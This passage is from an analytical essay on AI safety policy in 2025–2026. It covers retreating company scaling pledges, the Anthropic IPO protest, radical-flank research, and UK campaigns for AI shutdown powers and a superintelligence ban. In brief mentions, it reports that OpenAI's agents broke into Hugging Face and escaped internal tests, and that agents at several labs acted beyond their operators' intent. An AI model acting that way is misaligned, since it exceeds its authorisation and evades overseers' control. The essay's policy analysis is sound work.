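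In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause at stated danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute campaigns against superintelligence and several reviewers share its concerns, but anyone can check their conclusion by comparing the old and new policies.

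Christiano had noticed this weakness in 2023. Anthropic could drop the promise without any outsider's consent by publishing the policy change and getting its board's approval. He wanted effective independent oversight instead.

His prediction about regulation was more accurate. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and European rules, and Anthropic also claims that the policies informed these laws. Legislators might have written something similar anyway, but the policies gave them working examples. However, the two state laws require companies to publish a framework but not to pause. Christiano had wanted a good policy to state when development must stop, and Karnofsky had valued the policies largely because they could build agreement on when to stop.

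### Citing a weak rule, or being caught by it

Anthropic continued to cite its scaling policy in its own defence after weakening it. When Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 and accused the company of "gambling with our lives", it pointed to its testing and the policy. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* described the policy as setting out when to slow development, seven months after Anthropic had dropped its unilateral promise to do so. Readers could easily have thought the promise still stood. However, the company was using the policy to defend its reputation rather than to oppose a bill.

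Besides its scaling policy, Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to meet legal requirements such as those in SB 53. In a list of complaints that Mowshowitz reproduces, Nathan Calvin says the framework contains nothing binding about how the company uses models internally, and he considers it weaker than the scaling policy. Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility. Dickens had warned that companies might respond to such laws by writing frameworks that commit them to very little. Companies do have reason to be cautious in these documents, because a state can hold them to what they write.

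This is evidence for implied permission, because a company can comply with the law while promising less than it once did voluntarily. But the law didn't require Anthropic to weaken its own policy. Without the law, outsiders would have had only a policy that Anthropic could rewrite whenever it liked, and the company issued three more versions between February and the end of May.

A company that complies with a weak rule doesn't always use it to resist a stronger one. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53. Anthropic's Amodei moved from supporting transparency laws to asking for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. The closest example of a company offering a modest rule in place of potentially stricter ones is Anthropic's draft federal bill, which would have displaced parts of state law.

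Written commitments have also hurt the companies that made them. Because Anthropic's original scaling policy was public, reporters could show that the company had retreated from it, and the Wall Street Journal ran the story as Anthropic dialling back its safety commitments. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers based their grades largely on what companies had published or disclosed, and gave even the top-ranked company, Anthropic, only a C+.

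That might teach other companies to promise less. It is also weak evidence about transparency laws, because Anthropic made its promise voluntarily. A reporting law might have exposed damaging conduct in the Hugging Face case, but OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it. So far, the best evidence that modest measures expose companies comes from pledges that the companies could withdraw.

### Experts who withdrew their approval

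Approval from safety experts probably mattered most when Anthropic was small. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's seven founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough, and that most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community. A company with a worse reputation among safety researchers would have found it harder to hire them. Some might have worked for another developer, but others might have stayed out of the race.

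In November 2026, many people tried to withdraw that approval. The Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which appeared the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuses it of using safety branding to court investors, employees and the public while racing to build self-improving AI. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the center's announcement accused Anthropic of warning about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, dropping its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbying to weaken safety bills.

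The statement also says Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges". That does not fairly describe the February change, which the company announced and explained at length, but it might fit other changes better.

The signers included Tegmark, Soares and the leaders of ControlAI and PauseAI, as well as Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face. They agreed only that Anthropic does not deserve its reputation. The statement proposes no law, and people with such different aims could hardly have agreed on one.

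An Anthropic spokesperson repeated Amodei's "race to the top" argument to Nolan and said the company remained true to its vision of AI that puts safety and people at the centre. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told her that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

The protest did not stop the share sale, and Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. Its value had fallen closer to $1 trillion by late November, though not necessarily because of the protest. By then, the company could raise money without the safety movement's approval.

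The objection that advocates lend companies their credibility therefore applies more strongly to endorsing a company, or a pledge that carries its name, than to supporting a law. SB 53 applies to large developers, including those that safety experts distrust, so an advocate who campaigns for it doesn't vouch for any of them.

MIRI's president, Soares, says in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026) that he has no confident answer to whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you could do it more safely than your competitors. But he thinks anyone who takes on that responsibility has an even greater responsibility to do everything in their power to change the circumstances. By that standard, Anthropic's support for modest laws would not be enough if it had the influence to win stronger ones.

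### From whether to how

Karnofsky's own work is some evidence that modest measures divert attention. He wanted a global pause, yet he had spent much of the previous few months helping get companies to adopt scaling policies. He might not have campaigned for a pause otherwise, since he was unsure which policy, if any, to promote, but he thought at least someone should campaign for one.

Hubinger works on how to build AI safely, but he also talks about whether people can. In September 2026, he publicly confirmed some of Coxon's warnings, Fortune reported. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. He said this while still leading the company's alignment science work, which illustrates that candour alone doesn't slow development.

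Public debate about stopping the race to build stronger AI has grown while modest laws have spread. The call for a prohibition on superintelligence appeared in October 2025, a month after California's governor signed SB 53. Members of Congress proposed a ban the following year. In June 2026, Anthropic itself wanted AI companies to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their successors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement.

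The debate might have grown even faster without the modest laws, so the timing doesn't rule out that they diverted some attention from it. But it is hard to argue that passing SB 53 persuaded people that the larger question was settled.

### The White House Accord

Implied permission is easier to see in an agreement that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The companies made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (Webindia123, 2026) reported that the accord left room for later legislation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead,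 project optimism and police yourselves".

After the signing, Anthropic said that "you can't do safety from second place". Calvin included the remark in his list, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled it better. Anthropic had accepted modest oversight and defended racing at nearly the same time. But Amodei had made much the same argument for years and would presumably have kept making it without the accord.

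The accord probably didn't displace a stricter federal law that autumn, since none was close to passing. It could improve practice at companies that had done less than Anthropic, such as xAI, which the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had given a failing grade in July. But because the commitments are voluntary, a company that broke them would suffer mainly embarrassment.

Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, which would turn a voluntary promise into a modest law. Companies could instead cite the accord's audits as a reason to reject Khanna's licensing bill. That would be a much clearer case of using a weak rule against a stronger one than any in the history of scaling policies. The auditors could also help Khanna's case by publishing problems they find, if the companies let them.

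## Whether extreme demands make moderate ones look reasonable

Some supporters of a pause argue that their demand also helps moderates. They reason that a bill about incident reports looks mild when another group is demanding a halt to frontier AI. They often call this moving the Overton window, although the term originally meant something else.

### How a description became a tactic

In the mid-1990s, Joseph Overton of the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, suggested ordering the possible policies on a subject from the least government intervention to the most. For schools, the scale might run from no state involvement to a ban on private schools. The Overton window covers a few neighbouring policies on this scale.

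After Overton died in 2003, his colleague Joseph Lehman kept promoting the idea. Lehman (2009) wrote that politicians rarely move the window themselves. In a later article, The Daily Wire's *The Overton Window*, he added that shifting it always involves persuading people to prefer, or at least accept, a new policy. On this account, a group that wants a ban should argue for it until enough people agree. The account doesn't imply that an unsuccessful demand for a ban makes a weaker bill easier to pass. The window was also never a tested theory. Politico Magazine's *How an Obscure Conservative Theory Became the Trump Era's Go-to Nerd Phrase* (2018) quotes Lehman as saying it began partly as a way to explain to donors why they should support a think tank.

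The idea became tactical advice online. In 2006 the conservative writer Joshua Treviño described how an idea moves from unthinkable to radical, acceptable, sensible, popular and finally policy. A writer on the liberal site Daily Kos reproduced his account and told Democrats that "you win policy debates by crafting arguments for extreme positions". Treviño broadly approved, but cautioned that the method creates political possibilities and does not itself pass legislation. A 2007 post on the site went further, defining the strategy as exposing people to positions more extreme than the one you want. In Glenn Beck's 2010 thriller *The Overton Window*, the villains use the same trick, putting "a false extreme at both ends" so that the middle looks moderate.

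The New Republic reports that Overton thought it more effective to argue for an unthinkable idea than for small changes to an accepted one. He never wrote his theory down, so this is hard to check. Even by this account, he wanted people to accept the unthinkable idea itself.

In Slow Boring's *The myth of the Overton Window*, Matthew Yglesias accepts that Bernie Sanders's campaign for government health insurance for everyone made Joe Biden's health plan seem moderate. But he thinks this worked because Sanders was promoting a reasonable idea that other countries already use. He thinks calls to abolish the police, by contrast, made police reform a subject that Democratic leaders wanted to avoid. This is one commentator's reading of two campaigns, and other things affected both. Yglesias also objects to insincere demands, which hardly describes MIRI or ControlAI, since they really do want a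 ban. But they still have reason to consider his point that the demand itself must be reasonable, because a ban that legislators consider absurd may not make other proposals look sensible.

### Contrast and guilt by association

Sociologists call the influence of a movement's radicals on its moderates the radical flank effect. It can work through contrast, where the moderates seem more reasonable when compared with the radicals, or through association, where people's dislike of the radicals spreads to everyone on the same side. If contrast is stronger, a campaign for a ban should make a group that wants safety testing look less extreme and increase its support, while stronger association should do the opposite.

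Haines, in *Radical Flank Effects*, adds that radicalism depends on how far outside audiences see a group's aims, language and tactics as legitimate. The same demand can therefore seem radical to a senator and ordinary to a voter.

Herbert Haines made the first systematic study of the effect, using the finances of the American civil rights movement. His book, reviewed in Morgan's *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (1990), compared the outside income of seven organisations, from the moderate National Urban League to the radical Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, between 1952 and 1970. The moderates' income generally rose from 1957, while the most radical groups lost money after 1965. Haines concluded that the radicals had led white donors to support the moderates. He also noted that Congress passed its main civil rights laws during a crisis in which many Black Americans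 seemed to be rejecting gradual change, and that those laws met demands the moderate groups had long made.

The pattern fits the idea that radicals made the moderates look reasonable, but 46% of Haines's income figures were estimated or missing. His seven organisations also didn't include the Black Panthers or the Black Muslims, whose growing appeal was part of his argument. Haines couldn't observe how the same donors would have behaved without the radicals. They might have given more to the moderates because the whole movement was in the news, or because the moderates were winning.

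### Radical tactics and radical aims

In experiments reported in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) asked people to read about two groups in the same movement. They varied the first group's tactics and aims separately, so some participants read about a peaceful group with a radical aim and others about a destructive group with a moderate one. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and rated their support for it.

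One experiment, with 1,116 participants, concerned animal rights. The radical aim was to end all human consumption of animals, and the moderate aim was to improve factory farms. The radical tactics included blocking traffic and dousing delivery trucks with blood and entrails. The other, with 1,656 participants, concerned climate change. The radical aim was to end all use of fossil fuels within a year, and the radical tactics were damaging company property and throwing stones at employees' cars.

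Radical tactics raised support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale in the first experiment, and from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale in the second. Both increases are small, about 0.14 standard deviations. If you picked one person at random from each condition, the one who had read about radical tactics would be more supportive about 54% of the time.

Radical aims made almost no difference to support for the moderates. This result matters most for AI, because a demand for a ban is an aim rather than a tactic, and the groups that make it mostly use books, videos, briefings and lawful protest. In the closest comparison, some participants read about two peaceful groups with moderate aims, while others read about the same groups but with a radical aim for the first. Support for the moderate group was slightly higher in the second case, at 5.12 against 4.90 and 70.2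 against 68.4, but differences of that size could easily be due to chance. Participants rated the radical aims as much more radical than the moderate ones, so weak wording of the radical aims doesn't explain the result.

Support for the first animal rights group was 4.46 when it wanted better farms, but only 2.53 when it had the radical aim of ending the use of animals for food. This suggests that an advocate who adopted an extreme aim just to help her allies would lose a lot of support and help them little or not at all. But the moderates didn't lose support, which counts against the fear that a peaceful campaign for a ban must discredit everyone.

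Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public trusts actions more than mission statements, which groups write to look good. They acknowledge that their design favoured contrast, because participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other. If more time passed between the two readings, people might remember only that animal rights campaigners are extreme.

Later experiments have left the size of the effect uncertain. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, showed 485 people in Britain a made-up news article about two groups protesting against a university's cuts to sustainable catering. Support for the peaceful group was half a standard deviation higher when the other group was violent. In a second experiment, with 455 Americans and a protest against fracking, the gain was only 0.16 standard deviations and could have been due to chance. However, people who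 already sympathised with environmentalism did become more supportive.

Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, repeated the British experiment with 127 Americans and found almost no effect. The sample was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a gain as big as the original, but detecting the smaller gain in Simpson's experiments would have taken about 1,600 people. Kane's result is therefore evidence against a large effect but provides little evidence about a small one.

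| Experiment | Participants | What was radical | Change in support for moderates (standard deviations) | Distinguishable from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, animal rights | 1,116 | Tactics | +0.14 | Yes |
| Same experiment | 1,116 | Aims | +0.02 | No |
| Simpson and colleagues, climate | 1,656 | Tactics | +0.14 | Yes |
| Same experiment | 1,656 | Aims | +0.02 | No |
| Dasch and colleagues, catering | 485 | Tactics | +0.50 | Yes |
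| Dasch and colleagues, fracking | 455 | Tactics | +0.16 | No |
| Kane, catering | 127 | Tactics | +0.03 | No |

Only two of these experiments tested aims at all, and the same team ran both.

### Just Stop Oil and other real protests

The British group Just Stop Oil blocked roads and disrupted sporting events, though its main demand was fairly specific: an end to new licences for oil, gas and coal projects. Waging Nonviolence (2022) argued that such groups could increase support for moderates such as Friends of the Earth. A peaceful campaign for a ban on superintelligence is the opposite case, because it makes a sweeping demand without disruptive tactics.

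Researchers tested this with nationally representative surveys of 1,415 people before and after a week of Just Stop Oil protests on London's M25 motorway in November 2022. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with more support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth two weeks later. The study had no comparison group that had missed the news, and a UN climate summit took place the same month, so the protests may not have caused all of the added support. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) reports that surveys around real events provide very little support for a positive effect. Its own study of Just Stop Oil's three-year campaign found that the campaign had not turned the public against Britain's climate targets, but that its effect on support for the climate movement was ambiguous.

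There is stronger evidence that extreme protest damages public opinion of the protesters. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found across six experiments that it made people identify less with the protesters' movement, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports a similar result from two studies, one of 178 Australian students and one of 511 people in Britain. Extreme tactics alienated people from the activists, but the researchers found no evidence that these tactics reduced support for the wider movement.

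Studies of votes are less reassuring. Dasch and colleagues cite research in which violent civil rights protests led more white Americans to vote Republican, and in which a Green party received fewer votes near sites of environmental sabotage. They also cite research in which conservatives living near a mix of peaceful and violent Black Lives Matter protests in 2020 expressed more support for the protesters' main policy goals. Radicals could plausibly have all these effects at once, since people can agree with a policy and still vote against the party they connect with disorder. But nearly all of this research concerns disruption or violence, so it is a better guide to what would happen if AI protesters blocked roads than if they asked for a treaty.

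### What the AI examples can show

There seems to be no published experiment on radical flanks in AI, so advocates rely on examples. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) lists the pause letter of March 2023, the statement on extinction two months later, Biden's executive order that October and the first global AI safety summit in November. It concludes that a fringe concern became a mainstream political priority in under three years. The letters preceded the government action and may have helped bring it about, but ChatGPT had come out a few months before the first letter and could have prompted both. Officials may also have acted because well-known scientists persuaded them that the danger was real. That is Overton's original mechanism, and it doesn't require a contrast between extreme and moderate demands.

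In his 2024 exchange with Levin, Akash counted the pause letter, the extinction statement, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and even Yudkowsky's article in *Time* as strongly positive. Levin agreed about Hinton and the extinction statement, but replied that giving a warning is different from proposing radical action. He was unsure whether the pause letter had helped and was surprised that anyone thought the *Time* article had. Given this distinction, much of Akash's list is not evidence that extreme demands make moderate ones look reasonable. The extinction statement, for example, asked for no particular law, so it could not make another law look moderate.

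The *Time* article is a better test. In Levin's experience, talk of "bombing datacenters" sometimes seemed to help milder ideas and sometimes discredited them. Another forum participant said that Yudkowsky's talk of "nuking data centres" had made people less receptive. Yudkowsky had written about an airstrike on a rogue data centre, so at least one critic remembered a more extreme proposal than the one he made. His article also makes it hard to separate aims from tactics. He wanted governments to uphold an agreement, by force if necessary, but someone who hears only about "bombing datacenters" might think that activists want to bomb buildings themselves.

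Levin encountered both mechanisms, so both occur, but these anecdotes can't show which is more common. Someone who decides to ignore AI safety because of the article has a reason to quote it, whereas someone who finds a reporting rule more acceptable because of it has no reason to mention Yudkowsky. Akash's impression that policymakers don't mind radical ideas has the opposite weakness, because the officials he asked had agreed to talk to him. Neither man could know how these officials would have reacted if the article had never appeared.

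An experiment could answer part of this question by telling some participants about a peaceful campaign for a ban, then asking all participants about the same transparency bill. Another group could read an industry advertisement claiming that the bill is the first step toward the ban. Legislative staff would be more informative participants than the general public, but harder to recruit.

### When a radical wing should help

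The contrast effect requires people to see moderates and radicals as separate groups. In the experiments, the groups had different names and participants answered questions to check that they understood the descriptions. Moderates and radicals in AI safety are harder to tell apart. Karnofsky wanted a global pause while promoting company scaling policies, and opponents call both groups "doomers". Dickens saw little downside in ban campaigners endorsing SB 53, but legislators also learn from a public endorsement that the two demands have the same supporters. Moderates could create distance by attacking the idea of a ban, but those who privately want one would be misleading people. They would do better to explain that their bill doesn't contain a ban and stands on its own merits.

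The audience must also have heard of both wings. Just Stop Oil received more press coverage than Greenpeace or Friends of the Earth during its campaign. ControlAI's own videos have reached few people, so most voters could not have compared it with anyone. Legislators are more likely to know about the ban campaign because ControlAI briefs them, but a legislator who has met only ControlAI has no moderate group to compare it with. A hearing where both wings testified about the same bill would most closely match the conditions of the experiments.

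To make a moderate demand look reasonable, a larger demand must also seem radical to the people whose support the moderates need. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, about 60% of the public supported the six-month pause proposed in 2023. Calling for such a pause would therefore do little to make a reporting law look more reasonable to most people, though it might still work on legislators who consider a pause extreme.

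Finally, Simpson and colleagues expect the benefit to shrink, or even become a loss, if opponents convince the public that radicals and moderates are one group. Berglund and colleagues describe how the British government and right-leaning newspapers tried to connect Just Stop Oil with the Labour Party. AI companies and their allies have the same incentive to present an audit bill as the start of a ban. Moderates who distance themselves from radicals may still face other attacks, as when Sacks dismissed Amodei's November outline as regulatory capture even though Amodei opposes a general pause.

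Opponents can probably lump a movement's moderates with its radicals more easily when the radicals are strong. *Strength in Weakness*, a conference paper whose examples include Hamas and the Industrial Workers of the World, argues that weak radical groups make a movement's centre look moderate while strong ones damage its credibility. If this applies to peaceful campaigns too, the ban bill from Sanders and Casar helps moderates most while it has little chance of passing. As the bill gains sponsors, opponents can more plausibly warn that a reporting law would lead to a ban, though by then the campaigners may be close enough to winning the ban that this no longer matters to them.

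## How policymakers have received calls for a pause or a ban

Officials and legislators have faced real demands for a halt to AI development since March 2023, unlike the participants in those experiments, who read about invented campaigns or were asked about protests. A few have laughed at the idea, and many more have considered and rejected it. Others have rejected a halt but acted on the danger that prompted the demand, for example by holding a summit or setting up an institute. These reactions damage campaigners' credibility to different degrees, since an official who laughs may never listen again, while one who says no may still agree to another meeting.

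### Three documents in 2023

The Future of Life Institute's pause letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if AI companies would not stop voluntarily. Yudkowsky's article in *Time* followed within days. At the White House press briefing on 30 March 2023, Peter Doocy of Fox News quoted the article's prediction that everyone on Earth would die and asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether she agreed that this did not sound good. People in the room laughed. Jean-Pierre joked about Doocy's delivery and then described the administration's existing work on AI risks.

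Doocy phrased his question as a joke, so the laughter may have been for him, though advocates often cite this exchange as proof that Yudkowsky made the subject ridiculous. Doocy also didn't mention the treaty Yudkowsky wanted, so Jean-Pierre never rejected it.

The refusal was clearer in the Senate. At the 16 May hearing where Sam Altman testified, Senator Blumenthal opposed a moratorium, arguing that the rest of the world would not stop. He still took the danger seriously, and in September he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley published a framework that would require developers of advanced models to obtain licences. The pause letter probably deserves little credit for this, since Altman had proposed licensing to Blumenthal at the hearing.

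In April, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act publicly replied to the letter. They disagreed with its more alarmist statements but agreed with its main message that powerful AI needed political attention. They asked President Biden and the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, to call a global summit, but did not ask for a pause. Parliament was already discussing rules for general-purpose models.

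The British government published its AI policy in the same week as the pause letter, and proposed neither a new law nor a new regulator. The one-sentence extinction statement had a more visible effect. After it appeared on 30 May, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said his government was looking at the matter very carefully, and a week later he announced a summit. Von der Leyen quoted the statement to the European Parliament in September. Sunak quoted it in a speech in October, in which he also announced an AI Safety Institute and said that Britain would not rush to regulate. But he had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic six days before the statement came out, and they may have influenced him as much as the statement did.

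Biden's October 2023 executive order is harder to trace to any of the three. His deputy chief of staff told the Associated Press that Biden had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI, which gave him plenty more to worry about.

Sunak and von der Leyen both quoted the extinction statement, which asked for no particular policy, while neither the letter nor the article led to a pause anywhere. This fits Levin's view that giving a warning is different from proposing radical action. But the chief executives of the three leading companies signed the statement, so officials may have been responding to its signers as much as to its wording.

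### ControlAI's signatures

Very few legislators took a public position on the risk of extinction from AI in 2023. According to an assessment co-written by lgonza, the US congressman Ted Lieu was the only sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on the subject before ControlAI began its British campaign. By 5 May 2026, ControlAI had 125 signatures: 93 from members of the Commons and the Lords, in nearly equal numbers, and 32 from members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

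About three ControlAI staff members did most of the outreach. They wrote to politicians they had never met, briefed those who agreed to see them, and asked them to sign a short statement. The team held more than 160 meetings, and about 48.5% of the politicians they met who had not already backed the campaign went on to sign. The rate would probably be lower across Parliament as a whole, because a politician who agrees to meet a stranger about human extinction is probably more open to the idea than one who ignores the email. The rate also excludes anyone who signed without a meeting. If each of 160 meetings had been with a different uncommitted politician, about 78 would have signed, so many of the 125 signatures must have come in other ways.

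García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's work with British parliamentarians, describes the campaign in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Her team showed the draft statement to several MPs and parliamentary staff, who told her that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction". She kept the word, though at times she thought they were right. More than 100 politicians had signed by February 2026.

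ControlAI's campaign is good evidence against relying on a few insiders to judge where the Overton window lies. It also shows that the window can depend on who has already signed. The first supporters were the hardest to win because each took a risk alone. After 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing ControlAI to colleagues, and new supporters came more easily. García Martínez also attributes the growth in support to events outside the campaign, including sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development.

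The statement the politicians signed was more modest than ControlAI's reputation suggests. It says superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security", but it asks only that Britain deliver on its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. It doesn't mention a ban, a pause or a treaty, so someone who opposed a ban could sign it. The Labour government had made the promise itself, so a Labour MP who signed was asking the party's leaders to keep their word.

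In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who has led the campaign in Parliament, said success would mean official recognition of the threat and guardrails against it, but also serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities. Many people who want a halt would object to that investment.

The signatures therefore show that legislators will sign an alarming warning when the request attached to it is moderate, but they are poor evidence about support for a ban. Most people would place ControlAI at the maximal end of the movement, yet it won its first supporters with a request a moderate could have made. In the group's impact report, Andrea (2026) says openly that it wants national laws and international agreements to prevent superintelligence. García Martínez says that as politicians came to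 understand the subject, her team talked to them more directly about a prohibition, and that by December 2025 some MPs were calling for one. In January 2026 the House of Lords debated an international moratorium.

### How fast the campaign grew

The assessors compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it was at or near the top in how quickly it recruited parliamentarians, with fewer resources than any comparable campaign. The table shows ControlAI and the three campaigns that are easiest to compare with it, with monthly rates calculated from the assessors' figures.

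| Campaign | Supporters | Time | Supporters per month | MPs per month | Parliamentary staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | 7.8 | 2.9 | About 3 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 | 5.5 years | 3.7 | 2.9 | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 | 12 months | 7.3 | 7.3 | 3–5 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 9.8 | 9.8 | 10–20 |

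ControlAI's recruitment rate looks much less exceptional when only MPs are compared. The People's Pledge recruited them more than twice as fast, and Zero Hour matched ControlAI's rate with fewer parliamentary staff. The assessors count from December 2024, but García Martínez dates the first briefings and requests for support to September. Counting from September lowers ControlAI's total rate from 7.8 a month to about 6.3.

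The assessors reply, in effect, that ControlAI had a harder task than the other campaigns. A poll had found 61% support for an EU referendum before the People's Pledge began, and Zero Hour started after Parliament had adopted a net zero target and declared a climate emergency, whereas ControlAI had to explain what superintelligence was. The Big Ask collected signatures on a parliamentary motion, and signing one commits an MP to very little. These points are fair, but they depend on judgements about how hard each request was. The assessors rated the difficulty of ControlAI's request as "high", but it asked the government to keep an existing promise and could reasonably have received a lower rating.

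They also had a reason to judge ControlAI generously. They belong to the Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI commented on their draft and supplied some of the data, and they recommended that it receive more funding. They disclosed all of this and invited criticism. Readers can easily check the public signatures, but the 48.5% rate depends on ControlAI's records.

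The signatures also came mostly from people without executive power. Government disclosures from late 2024 to the end of 2025 list at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters, compared with about one for ControlAI. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office by May 2026, but the country had a new prime minister by the end of July.

Andrea reported that by March 2026 the group had briefed 279 lawmakers across several countries and staff at more than 90 US congressional offices. ControlAI, Connor Leahy, Max Tegmark and the head of MIRI had all testified at Canadian parliamentary hearings on superintelligence. An invitation to testify suggests that a committee takes someone seriously, though committees also invite people they expect to disagree with.

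### A power to shut systems down

In March 2026 ControlAI's supporters in the Commons backed an amendment to a cyber security bill, proposed by the Labour MP Alex Sobel. ControlAI helped draft it, and it had 11 co-sponsors from Labour, the Conservatives, Plaid Cymru and the independent benches. *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026), usually known as NC12, would let ministers take the power to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, during an emergency.

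To order a shutdown, ministers would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise an important computer network, and that this posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to essential services or severe harm to human life. They would have to explain the shutdown to Parliament within seven days, and operators could challenge some enforcement measures in the High Court. Data centres would have to install the necessary equipment and hold regular drills. Ministers would also report every six months on possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligent AI.

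The amendment is a staged demand, because it would create a power for use in an emergency and leave AI development alone until then. It covers only systems that a data centre has made available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services, so a model that escaped during a company's internal tests, as OpenAI's agents did in July, might fall outside it. The power would also be of little use against a system running abroad.

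Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists NC12 among many proposals that the Commons grouped for debate on 16 June. Only three amendments came to a vote that day, according to Vaz in *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. One of them would only have required a strategy for reducing dependence on foreign technology, and it lost by 255 votes to 77. A government with a large majority can defeat a mild amendment as easily as a radical one, so NC12's lack of progress is weak evidence that MPs found it extreme.

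Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reports that the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar shutdown powers in the House of Lords in September and called them a "vital safety net". In October the government put forward its own clause. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, it would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a 19 October amendment as a way to understand AI security incidents and stop them from recurring, with detailed rules to follow after consultation with industry.

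ControlAI's allies may have helped prepare ministers for this, but the summer's incidents gave the government a reason to act even without them. In *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament on 7 September about cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's own AI Security Institute in which agents had done things their operators had not intended.

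### Sobel's bill

The next day Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. ControlAI had drafted it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The bill would forbid AI systems that could seriously damage national security because they can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. It would also require monitoring of the technologies that lead to such systems and restrict their development. Offenders could face large fines or prison, and the government would have to seek a worldwide ban.

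MIRI's draft treaty sets its limits in chips and computing operations, whereas Sobel's bill defines the forbidden system by what it could do. Sobel's approach keeps the law focused on the danger and avoids a computing threshold that better algorithms would make obsolete. But prosecutors could struggle to prove what an unfinished system could do, so much would depend on how the bill's rules for earlier technologies worked. Few leading developers apart from London-based Google DeepMind are British, so the bill would probably matter more as a basis for diplomacy than as a restraint on the companies furthest ahead.

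On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers from several parties asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue an international agreement. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that they included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. This is much better evidence of support for a maximal demand than the earlier statement. Seventy is also a large number compared with the 93 Westminster politicians who had signed that statement by May, though it is only about one in twenty members of the two houses.

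OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic two days before the date on the letter. Some signers might have refused to sign in the spring, before these events, so the comparison doesn't show that a ban was always nearly as popular as regulation.

The government said the bill was not the right approach. Parliament scheduled its next stage, a second reading, for 13 November, but Parliament rarely has time for bills from ordinary MPs, and such bills almost never become law without government support. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described a debate on 19 November as the first in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI, so MPs had apparently not debated Sobel's bill on 13 November. Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP who had co-sponsored NC12, planned to ask the government to restrict "runaway machine intelligence"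 and to regulate the most powerful systems.

### What British ministers accepted

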